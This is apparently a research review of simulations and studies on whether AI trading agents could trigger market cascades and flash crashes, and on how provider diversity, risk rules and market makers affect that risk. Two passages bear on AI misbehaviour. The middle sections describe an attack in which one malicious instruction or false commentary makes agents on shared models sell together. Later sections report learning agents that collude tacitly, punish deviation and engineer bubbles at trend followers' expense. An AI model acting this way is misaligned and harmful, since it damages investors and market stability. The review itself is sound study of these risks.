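Rosenzweig also tested the effect of a single large purchase. When prices were fairly steady, the effect faded, but above a certain level of volatility, the purchase set off a self-sustaining run of price changes. All the agents supplying bids and offers in this model were alike, so the results don't show whether a more varied group would last longer.

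Crash rates in such simulations depend heavily on how the experimenter sets the traders' behaviour. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) used the same four types of bitcoin trader in every run, including market makers who leave when volatility rises. Crashes occurred in 17.6% of runs when a language model suggested the behaviour, 15.2% when it came from earlier studies and 0.8% when they drew it at random from a broad range.

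## Would running agents on different models prevent a cascade?

Running agents on different models probably wouldn't prevent a cascade, unless the problem starts inside one company's model. When Kohli simulated AI wealth managers and spread their clients evenly across ten providers, the worst market-wide selling changed by only 0.2%. Varying the agents' risk rules, slowing their trades and capping their share of trading cut it by 63%.

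Using several models is still a common proposal. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for an investment team of AI agents, recommends it because 21 agents with different methods could otherwise end up making "a single hidden bet". That advice protects one investor, but Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the idea to whole markets in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*. If many trading agents run on one model, an attacker could use a single malicious instruction to make them all sell at once on a day when the market is already under strain. Such an attack becomes more rewarding as more agents run on the same model. Using different models removes the shared weakness.

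The main objection is that trades move prices regardless of which model produced them. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Penalize the Common Trade* that two funds with different models may read the same filings, pursue similar goals and buy the same shares. In Wang and Saxena's market, mixing three companies' models made almost no difference after a false headline, because all three sold in response. Whether different models help therefore depends on how agents turn their opinions into orders.

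### From a view to an order

Kohli's market contains the shares of 20 large US companies and moves forward one day at a time. Real returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days, supply the price changes that would happen without any agents. In the main runs, agents manage 5% of the market. Each agent goes through four steps:

- **View.** The agent forms an opinion of each share. About 29% of the variation in these opinions is common to all providers, 31% comes from the client's own provider and 40% from the client's circumstances.
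- **Allocation.** Each client has a normal proportion of money in shares, between 30% and 90%. The agent shifts money towards the shares it prefers, but only updates this plan when the client talks to it.
- **Risk check.** Every day, the agent checks whether it must sell to stay within the client's limits. Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which reduces holdings when prices swing too much. Under a separate rule, 30% halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
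- **Order.** If a holding is more than half a percentage point away from its target, the agent trades the same day.

The first step determines how alike the views are. The average correlation between two clients' views is

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × H)

where H is the chance that they share a provider, 0.6 is the part of a view that comes from the model, and 0.48 is the part of that which all models share, based on the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured. At the consumer market shares described earlier, H is 0.66 and the correlation is 0.49. With a huge number of equal providers, H approaches zero, but the correlation drops only to 0.29. These correlations are the source of Kohli's estimates of two and 3.5 independent investors.

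Kohli measures the harm by comparing each share's price with what it would have been without the agents' orders, then averaging the gap over the 20 shares. The main measure is how far this average falls over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

These levels are rough, since another set of runs, also with agents managing 5%, gave 1.95%. Kohli therefore tested each change by running each market twice, with and without it, keeping the clients, views and underlying returns the same.

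### What changing the providers did

The table shows the effect of each change on the worst five-day falls. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% | ±5 |
| Three equal providers | +2% | ±5 |
| Views depend much more on the client | +6% | ±3 |
| Large random noise added to each view | +12% | ±4 |
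| Trades spread over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Cap on the agents' share of trading | −35% | ±4 |
| Varied risk-rule settings | −52% | ±6 |
| Spread trades, cap and varied rules together | −63% | ±4 |
| All three, plus ten providers and more personal views | −62% | ±8 |

The changes that made the agents' opinions more varied did not help the market as a whole. Random noise made the agents keep changing their opinions, so their annual trading rose from about the value of their portfolios to more than 11 times that value. This left clients worse off by the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

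Kohli also tested whether concentration among providers could serve as a warning sign. In 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, concentration predicted later falls no better than guessing the average each time. A measure that combined swings in the agents' total orders with market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in those falls.

### Why shared views mostly cancelled out

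An agent usually sells one company's shares to buy another's. If thousands of agents make the same trade, one share falls and the other rises, while the average of all 20 hardly moves. In August 2007, the funds with overlapping holdings caused a similar pattern, with heavy losses in particular shares and little sign of trouble in the index.

Price impact determines whether these switches affect a simultaneous market-wide sale. Suppose agents' risk rules make them sell 4% of a normal day's volume in each of two shares. If price impact follows a square-root law and daily volatility is 2%, both prices fall 0.4%.

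Suppose the agents also agree that share A is better than share B, and their orders to switch from B to A equal 16% of a day's volume in each share. The combined orders are then net purchases of 12% in A and net sales of 20% in B. A rises about 0.7% and B falls about 0.9%, so the average of the two falls only 0.1%. Under the square-root law, each extra sale in B lowers the price less because sales there are already heavy, while the same sale in A cancels purchases that would have raised the price.

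If each 1% of volume instead moved the price by 0.1%, the switch would raise A by 1.6% and lower B by 1.6%. The risk-rule sales would then lower both by 0.4%, so the average would fall by 0.4%.

Kohli's results fit this explanation. Under the square-root law, when agents made bolder bets on individual shares, the worst market-wide fall was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% with completely independent views. When price impact was proportional to order size, the effect of concentration was too small to distinguish from zero. Whether similar views measurably softened a market-wide fall therefore depended on the form of price impact, but using different providers did not make the market measurably safer in either case.

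Using different providers also did little to stop agents crowding into the same shares. For the agents making bolder bets, an equal split among ten providers reduced extreme moves of shares relative to the market by about 5%, while making agents' views depend more on the client reduced them by 15%. Kohli recommends both changes to reduce crowding, but the evidence for using different providers is weaker.

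### Why risk rules sell together

So many agents sell at once because of how Kohli sets the volatility target. Each client's maximum annual volatility is 20% of the client's normal proportion in shares, so a client who normally holds 90% in shares is allowed 18%, and one who holds 30% is allowed 6%.

Suppose the market's estimated volatility doubles from 20% to 40%. The first client's portfolio now has a volatility of about 36% and the second's about 12%. Both agents must halve their clients' shareholdings, although one client is much more cautious than the other. This calculation is the same whichever model each agent runs on.

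The sales are large. If agents hold 5% of the market and the agents that follow the rule manage half of that money, they sell 1.25% of all shares when they halve their holdings. If each share changes hands about once a year, as Kohli assumes, that equals about three days of normal trading.

Giving agents different volatility targets and letting some react more slowly to new data spreads these sales out. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying these settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days reduced them by only 19%. Slower trading cannot prevent a rise in volatility caused by real news, so the agents still share a trigger for selling.

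The opposite was true of the loss rule. Spreading its sales over five days reduced the worst falls by 34%, while varying its settings further had no clear effect. The rule already triggers at different points for different clients, because a 15% portfolio loss requires shares to fall about 17% for a client with 90% in shares, but 50% for a client with 30%. Once triggered, however, it sells half of the holdings at once.

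All three measures combined kept working under 14 alternative assumptions, including proportional price impact, with reductions of 59% to 70%. In another test, Kohli let price impact rise with market volatility, to imitate traders withdrawing their bids. When it could rise to three times its usual level, one of the three markets without safeguards collapsed completely, which suggests that the simulation's usual settings may understate the risk. All three markets with the combined measures survived.

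### When one provider fails

Different providers do help if one of them makes a mistake the others don't. To test this, Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned data source or a misreading of the news might.

| Agents affected | Deepest fall caused |
|---|---|
| The largest consumer provider (80% of agents) | 1.05% |
| The largest business provider (40%) | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers (10%) | 0.19% |
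| Every provider, at consumer market shares | 1.22% |
| Every provider, with ten equal shares | 1.28% |

This makes Kohli's findings easier to reconcile with Nagaraj and Lee's argument. Nagaraj and Lee start from an attack on a shared model, the one case in which Kohli also found that dividing agents among providers limits the damage. But dividing them offers no protection if the same instruction misleads every company's model. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, the same false commentary misled both Google's and Anthropic's models, so attacks that work across companies are plausible.

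More providers also mean more companies that can fail. If each had the same chance of failure, ten providers would have twice as many failures as five, on average. Diversity helps by reducing the most damage a single failure can do, which matters most if only a large price fall can start a cascade.

### Why funds still crowd into the same trade

Even funds that know about crowding may not avoid it. Benhamou and colleagues show why with a small theoretical game in which N funds receive the same signal. Each fund chooses how much of the trade to take on, and everyone's orders make the trade less profitable. A fund acting in its own interest takes a position of

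a / (h + L(N+1))

where a is the signal's strength, h is the cost of risk and L is the combined cost of price impact and forced selling. The position that would be best for all the funds together is

a / (h + 2LN)

With ten funds, a and h equal to 1, and L equal to 0.1, each fund chooses 0.476 when 0.333 would be best for the group, so together they take on 43% too much. Each fund counts its own cost but ignores most of the cost it imposes on the others. Funds with different forecasts and attitudes to risk ignore that cost too, so the excess doesn't depend on the funds being identical.

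In a second version, the funds respond to returns that their own trades have affected. Price swings grow when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the price impact, the number of funds trading the same way, and the strength of each fund's response. Changing a fund's model changes this product only if it also changes the fund's trades. The swings alternate between rises and falls, so this version models instability in general, not a one-way cascade.

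Benhamou and colleagues suggest penalising the common trade after a model has made its recommendation. They tested this on ten exchange-traded funds from 2012 to July 2026. Each week, the strategy marked down the funds that had moved most closely with the main shared pattern in recent returns, then held the three with the highest scores. The portfolio's largest loss from a peak shrank from 23.6% to 14.1%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement. A test on past prices also cannot show whether the method would steady a market in which many people used it.

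### What the simulation assumes about people

Kohli's conclusion about views depends on how much clients let their agents move into cash. Each agent starts with a set proportion in shares and makes modest adjustments, so most opinions move money from one share to another. If clients let their agents move everything into cash, a shared fear about the economy could produce market-wide selling directly. Kohli's test with pessimistic agents gives some support to this. In a market with only one share, such as Wang and Saxena's, agents have no other share to switch into.

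Clients in the simulation also talk to their agents more when markets move. The chance of a conversation on a given day is 10% after no move, 25% after a typical move and 55% after a move three times that size. The risk check runs every day, whether or not there is a conversation, and its trades don't need the client's approval. Robinhood's own agents ask for approval by default. Requiring approval would probably spread out the sales, as staged trading does.

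No one knows how many real agents follow volatility or loss rules. Kohli modeled these rules on the ones professional funds and portfolio insurers use, because large-scale data on AI agents' orders do not yet exist. If few customers choose such rules, these rules would matter less than they do in the simulation, and other similarities between agents could matter more. The simulated agents also run on equations rather than language models, so they cannot all misread an unusual event in a way the equations leave out.

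### Agents that see the market alike

In calm markets, agents' forecasts may make the agents look more different than they are. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) divides an agent's forecasting into two parts. The first turns raw market data into a set of features, such as a recent trend. The second weights the features and adds them up to make a forecast. Two agents can use the same features with different weights, as might happen if two firms adapted the same underlying model differently.

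The invented example below shows why this could matter. Agents A and B both record the recent price move and the trading volume, but react to volume in opposite ways. Agent C records how far the price is from its estimate of fundamental value.

| Agent | Features | Forecast on a calm day | Forecast after a 6% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Price move, volume | +0.2% | −2.8% |
| B | Price move, volume | −0.2% | −2.0% |
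| C | Gap between price and value | −0.2% | +2.2% |

On the calm day, B and C make the same forecast, which differs from A's. After the fall, the price move dominates A's and B's inputs, so both forecast further losses and sell. C calculates that the share is underpriced and buys. Someone who compared only the calm-day forecasts would have concluded that A differs from B as much as it does from C.

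Qiu and Han expect shared features to destabilize the market in two stages. First, the agents' similar forecasts produce smooth price trends, which lower measured volatility and lead the agents to take larger positions. Ignoring trading costs, an agent's ideal position in their model quadruples when measured volatility halves. A shock then raises measured volatility, and many agents cut their large positions at nearly the same time. Qiu and Han also expect the danger to rise sharply once the average difference between the agents' features falls below some threshold, before the agents become identical.

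A planned simulation would use two groups of agents to test whether shared features are a danger in their own right. The groups' average disagreement in forecasts would match to within 5%, but only one group would share similar features. Both would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If shared features are a danger, the groups should behave alike in the calm period and differ under stress. Other runs would vary the agents' attitudes to risk and learning speeds, or hold price impact constant, to rule out other explanations.

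The draft reports no results from these simulations, so the argument remains a hypothesis, although the draft's policy section refers to the threshold as a finding. The design also gives all the agents the same estimate of volatility, even when their features and attitudes to risk differ, so the experiment could not show whether shared features are dangerous without that shared estimate.

Real trading records could eventually help test two different predictions. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* predicts that if agents' similarity comes from shared signals, the spread of returns among AI-run institutions should be about as wide in a crisis as in calm markets. Qiu and Han's theory implies that agents' forecasts and positions should become more similar in a crisis, which would probably narrow the spread.

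### When likeness reduces losses

Shared limits can sometimes protect the agents that follow them. *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* simulated traders who adjust their strategies based on their profits and losses. Liquidity shrank as their combined orders and market volatility grew. Every trader had a volatility target and a borrowing limit. The study varied price impact, learning speed and the traders' similarity, then measured the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

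Similarity among the traders reduced the worst losses when price impact was high and they learned quickly. Their combined orders made volatility jump, which triggered all their limits at once, before the largest losses occurred.

Suppose a trader with $100 of capital borrows another $100 to hold $200 of shares. The price falls 3% and then another 15%. If the trader keeps all the shares, the loss is about $35. If the first fall triggers a rule that halves the holding, the loss is about $21. The smaller loss doesn't mean the market was safer, because the trader sold $97 of shares just as liquidity was shrinking, and many others did the same.

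In Kohli's replay of the 2008 crisis, the low point was about 1.5 percentage points less deep with agents managing 10% of the market than without them. The agents sold early and began buying again before the bottom, but along the way they pushed prices down by as much as 6%. In the replay of the faster 1998 sell-off, they made the low point 2.5 percentage points deeper.

The two simulations gave different results on how much harm shared risk rules do, and the difference remains unresolved because nobody has run both studies' tests in the same market.

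### Which likeness matters for which fall

The five kinds of similarity lead to different kinds of price fall, so no single kind of variety protects against all of them. The table combines Kohli's results with those of Wang and Saxena.

| Kind of fall | Likeness that matters most | Would different models help? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole market falls over several days as volatility rises | Risk rule and timing | Not measurably |
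| One share crashes within minutes of false news | Inputs, holdings and timing | Only if some models doubt the news |
| One provider's model fails or comes under attack | Model | Yes, roughly in line with how many agents avoid the faulty model |
| Money rushes out of a few shares and into others | Inputs and holdings | Slightly |
| Agents deepen a fall that began without news | Model and holdings | Yes, if the new models do not sell on falling prices |

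The evidence is strongest for the first and third rows, though it comes from one simulation with daily steps. The second row matters most for a flash crash, where the agents' holdings limit how much they can sell and their timing determines how quickly the orders arrive. If a false report convinces every model, using different providers won't help, but agents that own different shares or act at different times would still put less strain on any one order book.

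## Can agents that learn by trading arrive at bubbles and crashes together?

In simulations, trading agents that learn only from their own profits and losses can end up acting together without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. Simple agents learn to trade cautiously, which makes prices less accurate but does not cause a crash. More dangerously, agents that can plan ahead learn to inflate a bubble and then sell out of it together.

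### How an agent learns from one trade

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each order it can place. Each entry estimates how much that order will earn in that situation, counting later profits as well as the immediate one. After each trade, the agent updates a single entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

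The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ sets how much later profits count. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95. Suppose the agent estimates the value of a large purchase at 20, and its highest estimate for any action in the next situation is also 20. If the purchase earns 3, the latest experience gives a value of 3 + 0.95 × 20, or 22, and the agent's estimate rises to 20.02.

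Each trade changes the table only slightly, so the agent needs a great many trades to learn. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random in case a better order exists. It does this less often as training goes on.

### Earning more by trading less

Dou and colleagues put two of these agents in a simulated market as informed speculators, who know what the asset is worth. The market also includes noise traders, who trade at random, and a group of investors who ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders. The asset then pays out its value, and a new asset replaces it in the next period.

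A simplified example shows why the speculators might gain from caution. A share usually costs $100 but is worth $112 today, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares bought.

| What the two speculators do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 each | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 each | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

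Both speculators earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more by abandoning the arrangement while the other keeps to it. Economists have generally thought that people need to communicate to sustain such an arrangement. The simulated agents sustained it without communicating. In a market with little noise trading, they earned about 10% more than competing speculators would have. That gain was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel.

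The amount of noise trading determined what kept the agents trading cautiously. When there was little, the price revealed how the other agent had traded. Each agent could see the previous period's price and value, and an unusually large price move suggested that someone had traded aggressively. Both agents then traded aggressively in the next period, which cut both their profits and in effect punished any agent that had abandoned caution. They had learned by trial and error that caution was profitable after a moderate price move and aggression was profitable after a large one.

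The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected order to the market after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's typical trade had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of about the same strength, which had mostly faded after two periods. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents during training, the extra profit disappeared.

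With heavy noise trading, agents can't learn enough about each other from prices for this to work. They still held back, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a large purchase at 20 and a small one at 19.9. It makes a large purchase just as noise traders are buying, so the price jumps and the purchase loses 30. The agent's estimate for large purchases drops to 19.69, so it switches to small ones and rarely tries a large one again. If the noise traders had sold instead and the purchase had earned 30, the estimate would have risen to 20.29. The agent would then have kept making large purchases, and their ordinary results would have corrected the estimate.

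Only bad luck, therefore, does lasting damage to an estimate. Large orders are more exposed to luck, so both agents end up avoiding them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". The same behavior appeared with little noise trading if the market had few of the investors who ignore news. In markets with many of them, the extra profit was largest when noise trading was very light or very heavy.

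By either route, more collusion meant lower liquidity and less informative prices. In the example, competing speculators move the price $8 of the $12 towards its new value, while cautious ones move it only $6. Informed speculators, like value traders, help move prices towards an asset's value, so a market where they hold back might correct a crash more slowly. The experiment cannot test this, because each asset lasts only one period and a fall in its price cannot trigger further selling.

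### Agents that plan a bubble

The same three economists then studied agents that anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, and Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describe the simulated agents' strategy:

1. Good news raises the asset's value, and the speculators buy more than the news justifies.
2. The rising price attracts trend followers, whose purchases push it further above value.
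3. The speculators sell together at the inflated price.
4. The price falls back to value, and the trend followers bear the losses.

The strategy also works in reverse. The speculators can push the price below value, wait for trend followers to sell, and buy back cheaply. A fall below value followed by a recovery has the shape of a flash crash.

The invented example below shows why trend followers matter so much. A share is worth $100 throughout, every 100 shares bought or sold move the price by $1, and everyone in a round trades at the same price. Two speculators buy 300 shares each in round 1 and sell them in round 3. For each $1 that the price moved in the previous round, strong trend followers trade 80 shares in the same direction, and weak ones trade 50.

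| Round | Speculators | Price with strong trend followers | Price with weak trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 600 | $106.00 | $106.00 |
| 2 | Wait | $110.80 | $109.00 |
| 3 | Sell 600 | $108.64 | $104.50 |
| 4 | Out of the market | $106.91 | $102.25 |
| 5 | Out of the market | $105.53 | $101.13 |

When trend following is strong, the speculators buy at $106 and sell at $108.64, a profit of $2.64 a share, but they lose $1.50 a share when it is weak. The price eventually returns to $100 in both cases. The difference in profit matches Dou's finding that the planning agents settle on the destabilising strategy when trend following is strong. The model limits how much arbitrageurs can trade against a wrong price. If they could sell without limit, they would end the bubble before the speculators could profit from it.

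The speculators also have to rely on each other not to sell early, and a bigger bubble makes that harder. With strong trend followers, if both speculators wait until round 5 to sell, each makes $8.17 a share. But a speculator who sells in round 4 makes $8.71 and leaves the other with $5.77. Punishment is also difficult, because if one speculator sells early, there may be no large bubble for the other to end. According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems with a more complicated version of the price-triggered punishment. Goldstein reports that the simpler Q-learning agents did not behave this way.

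It is unclear how quickly such a crash would happen, because the model runs in trading periods that neither Dou nor Goldstein converts into seconds or days. As with the cascades described earlier, the speed depends on how often the agents trade. It also depends on the trend followers, who have to notice the rise and buy before the speculators can sell to them. The episode could be over within seconds if the trend followers are fast programs, but it would probably last much longer than a typical flash crash if they are people. The model is therefore better evidence that agents can learn to create reversals than that they can create flash crashes.

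Learning agents can make a fall last longer even without planning or punishment. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* models a theoretical market with a herd that always trades in the direction of the last price move. Other agents can join the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against it always loses money on average, because the herd's next orders move the price against the agent's position.

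Joining the herd is profitable only if enough other agents join too. Suppose the herd moves the price by 0.5% each round, and buying and later selling costs 0.3% in fees. An agent that joins expects to earn 0.5% times the chance that the price keeps moving in the same direction, minus the fee, so it profits on average only if that chance exceeds 60%. If the chance is 55% when nobody joins and 70% when everyone does, the agents will either all join or all stay out, depending on where they start. When the herd affects the price as much as ordinary news does, prices fall for an average of 6.3 periods in a row. If the same number of traders always traded against the last move, the average would be 1.2.

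### When learners get in each other's way

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) found that learning agents can also harm a market by disrupting each other's learning. Its agents use neural networks instead of tables, so they can split their money in any proportion between a share and a safe asset. The researchers based the simulated market on US investors' holdings from 1982 to 2021 and on ten companies, including IBM and Coca-Cola. Buying 1% of a company's shares in this market raises the price by about 2.7%, so the agents strongly affect the prices they learn from.

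The agents learned sensible strategies. They invested more when public information pointed to higher returns, and they helped absorb temporary increases in the supply of shares. But as more of them traded, they fell further short of what perfectly informed traders would have achieved. Each agent's random experiments moved prices, and the others could not distinguish these moves from the effects of their own trades. As a result, the agents increased their positions too much when they faced more competitors, and reduced them too little when they had more money.

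Gufler and colleagues deliberately prevented collusion by hiding anything that depended on past trades from their agents. This may help explain why their agents traded too aggressively when there were many of them, while those of Dou and colleagues traded too cautiously. Prices moved more than they ideally would in response to temporary changes in supply, but the agents still made the market more liquid than it would have been without them. This is evidence that learning agents help less when many trade together than tests of a single agent would suggest, but it is not evidence that they cause crashes.

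### Do the agents have to be alike?

The answer probably differs between the two kinds of collusion. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* reports that both persist across a broad range of learning rates, and its tests include speculators that learn at different rates. But those speculators all use forms of Q-learning, which is an important similarity.

The collusion that comes from bad luck seems to depend more on how similar the agents are. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) wrote that it works "provided they use equally naive algorithms". The first example shows why. If one speculator holds back by mistake and the other doesn't, the second can buy 450 shares and take most of the profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the related point that markets can work well even when individual traders are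 naive, as long as their errors are independent.

Evidence from online selling suggests that mixing different kinds of algorithm can break collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language-model agent tried to hold its price at 1.59 to encourage stability. Its rival, a Q-learning agent, kept changing prices, so the language-model agent cut its own to 1.51, and the pair never settled on high prices. Traders don't see each other's prices in the same way, so the result may not carry over to financial markets.

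The planned bubble needs trend followers as well as planning speculators. Without traders who chase the price, the speculators would have no one to sell to at the top. Adding trend followers therefore makes the market more varied but also makes the bubble more profitable. Having more independent speculators might protect the market better, because both kinds of collusion in the first study weakened as the number of speculators rose. The published summaries don't report any test of whether the planned bubble weakens in the same way.

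### Could real trading agents learn this?

The main objection is that the training is unrealistic. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, that is about 231 days to 1,600 years of nonstop trading. Hao Yang, an economist who discussed the paper at a workshop, questioned whether traders would train an algorithm for so long or have enough data to do so (Yang 2025). Yang also pointed out that market conditions are likely to change between episodes, while the simulated market keeps the same rules throughout.

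Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't have to train their agents in live markets. Hedge funds often train theirs in simulated markets first, much as developers train self-driving cars in virtual traffic. The computing is also manageable, since an experiment of 1,000 simulations took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. Goldstein adds that people may act differently in a laboratory because they know they are in an experiment, but that this concern doesn't apply to algorithms.

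This answers the objection about time better than the one about changing conditions. An agent may follow the same rules in a real market, but those rules suit the market it trained in. The simulated speculators also learned while trading against each other. Two rival firms would probably train their agents separately, each against its own imitation of the competition, and the punishments an agent learned might then have no effect on how its real rival behaves. A more realistic test would pair agents from separate training runs in a market new to both.

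Shared caution could prevent some crises. In Yang's simulations of currency speculation, Q-learning agents chose to attack a currency less often, which avoided setting off a crisis. In the market Dou and colleagues studied, however, the same habit of avoiding risky orders kept prices further from value.

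## What do human market makers do that automated traders do not?

In some markets, human market makers have kept trading through volatile hours when automated ones cut back. But humans have also abandoned markets in a panic, and some of what looks like good judgment in those who stayed may come from a formal duty to quote prices or from slow reactions. A language model might be able to copy the judgment, but it would still need money to buy with and permission to risk it.

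The table compares typical cases, although individual firms differ.

| | Human market maker | Automated market maker | Language-model agent trading for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to quote | Only on some exchanges | Only under some contracts | None |
| Capital and holding period | Own or firm's money, usually for less than a day | Firm's money, often for seconds or minutes | Customer's money, for as long as the strategy requires |
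| Speed | Seconds | Thousandths of a second or less | Often minutes |
| Use of context | News, conversation, local knowledge | Mostly prices, orders and coded news | Any text it receives |
| Freedom to stop | Can walk away, sometimes in breach of a duty | Can cancel every bid at once | Can stop at any time |
| Reputation | Matters face to face | Matters little on an anonymous screen | Matters little on an anonymous screen |

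### Why market makers stop buying

Market makers stop buying when they reach a limit on their holdings, as the fast traders of May 2010 did, or when they suspect that sellers know something they don't, a risk economists call adverse selection.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $98 or $102. Some traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If 20% of traders are informed, a market maker breaks even by bidding $99.60, because the share is slightly more likely to be worth $98 when someone wants to sell it. If 50% are informed, the break-even bid drops to $99. A sudden wave of selling can look like a rise in the number of informed traders, so market makers may lower their bids well before anyone runs out of money.

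Human market makers face the same risks as automated traders, and they did not reliably supply bids on 19 October 1987, despite having both judgment and a formal duty to keep trading orderly. Floor traders on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and dealers on Nasdaq both withdrew from the market that day, according to *Liquidity Provision Under Stress* (Raman, Robe and Yadav, 2016). The Brady Commission's account was more mixed. Some of the NYSE's specialists, the market makers responsible for particular shares, bought through the fall while others sold.

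Some human market makers have kept working during extreme price swings. In 2026, Brent crude rose to $119 a barrel and then fell to $84 within 23 hours. The Financial Times' *Inside one of the wildest days the oil market has ever seen* describes a human market maker at the London firm Onyx Commodities working through that session. This account covers one trading floor, so it doesn't show how many other market makers withdrew.

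### Fast traders in one falling share, or in many

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders usually helped when a single share moved sharply, but not when several moved sharply together. A version of the study in Sokolov (2017), *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, used data on 26 high-frequency trading firms trading 40 large shares on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. For each share, the researchers adjusted for the movement of the whole market and selected the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes. This gave 45,200 moves, with an average size of 0.48%.

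On average, the fast firms traded against these moves, even when the price change turned out to be permanent. But when several stocks moved at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Sokolov suggests that their combined positions became risky enough to trigger automatic controls. For example, a firm that will hold at most $5 million of stock can buy $1 million of one plunging stock and stay within its limit. If ten stocks plunge together, buying $1 million of each would take it to twice its limit.

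The data cover only trades on Nasdaq, which handled 30–40% of trading in these shares. The researchers could not rule out that the firms were supplying liquidity there while taking it elsewhere, though they thought this unlikely.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, reached a harsher conclusion. They studied 37 large French shares in 2013, using data that identified the type of trader and the type of account. They looked for prices that moved persistently in one direction and unusually fast relative to their normal volatility, and found 148 flash crashes, with an average fall of 1.35% over 9.5 minutes. Of these, 27 came in two clusters, when 13 or 14 shares crashed together.

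Fast traders at investment banks, trading for their own firms, did most of the early selling. They probably had good information, since much of each fall was permanent. What happened next depended on how many shares were falling:

- **In the other 121 crashes**, the banks' market makers bought on average, though some began selling shortly before the low. Prices later recovered by about 0.33%.
- **In the two clusters**, the banks' market makers sold too, and near the low they sold about as heavily as the traders who had started the fall. Prices later recovered by about 0.78%, a sign that they had overshot further.

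Market makers at specialist high-frequency firms kept their holdings close to zero throughout, but they helped push prices down by repeatedly lowering their quotes.

The two studies agree about falls in many shares at once. Their disagreement about single shares may arise partly because they counted different events. Shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes on 25 June 2013, which Bellia and colleagues counted as a flash crash. The largest ten-second fall that day was only 0.25% and came before the crash, when the price was fluctuating without a trend, so a search for extreme ten-second moves would have missed the crash.

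Evidence from shorter windows is also inconclusive. Desagre and colleagues found that high-frequency traders worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds on Nasdaq, and that slower traders helped prices recover.

### Does a duty to quote keep them buying?

The market makers in the French data had agreed to post both bids and offers during the day and to supply a minimum volume of trades. In return, the exchange paid them a small rebate. Bellia and colleagues estimated that a market maker who absorbed all the net selling in a typical crash, about €1.4 million, would have received a €28 rebate. In the crashes outside the two clusters, the banks' market makers lost an average of €2,800.

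A quoting duty that applies to the whole day also lets a firm stop quoting for a while. Suppose a contract requires quotes for 95% of the trading day. The Paris market is open for eight and a half hours, so a firm could withdraw for 25 minutes without breaking the contract. The average crash lasted less than half that time.

Formal duties did seem to help on a more ordinary day. In July 2015, unrelated technical faults halted two US exchanges in the same week while the others stayed open. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, used the two halts as a natural experiment. Liquidity fell across the market when a halt removed designated market makers, who have a formal duty to support trading in particular shares, but stayed the same when a halt removed voluntary liquidity providers.

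The second halt, at the NYSE, lasted from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. on 8 July, according to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016). Total trading in NYSE-listed shares that day was within its usual range, so the halt provides little evidence about crashes. It also provides little evidence about people, because designated market makers rely heavily on programs. There is better evidence that market makers' duties help than that human involvement does, and the French crashes suggest that a mild duty fails when fulfilling it becomes expensive.

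### Orders that stay because nobody moves them

In the two French clusters, slower traders absorbed most of the selling near the low. Most of their purchases came from bids they had posted well before the crash and had not moved in time, so what looks like human steadiness was partly accidental.

Slow traders acting for clients lost an average of about €3,200 per crash in the clusters, although the estimate is so uncertain that they may have lost nothing. Slow traders using their own money gained about €1,400 per crash outside the clusters. The slow group could include programs as well as humans, because the French regulator classified traders mainly by how quickly and how often they cancelled orders.

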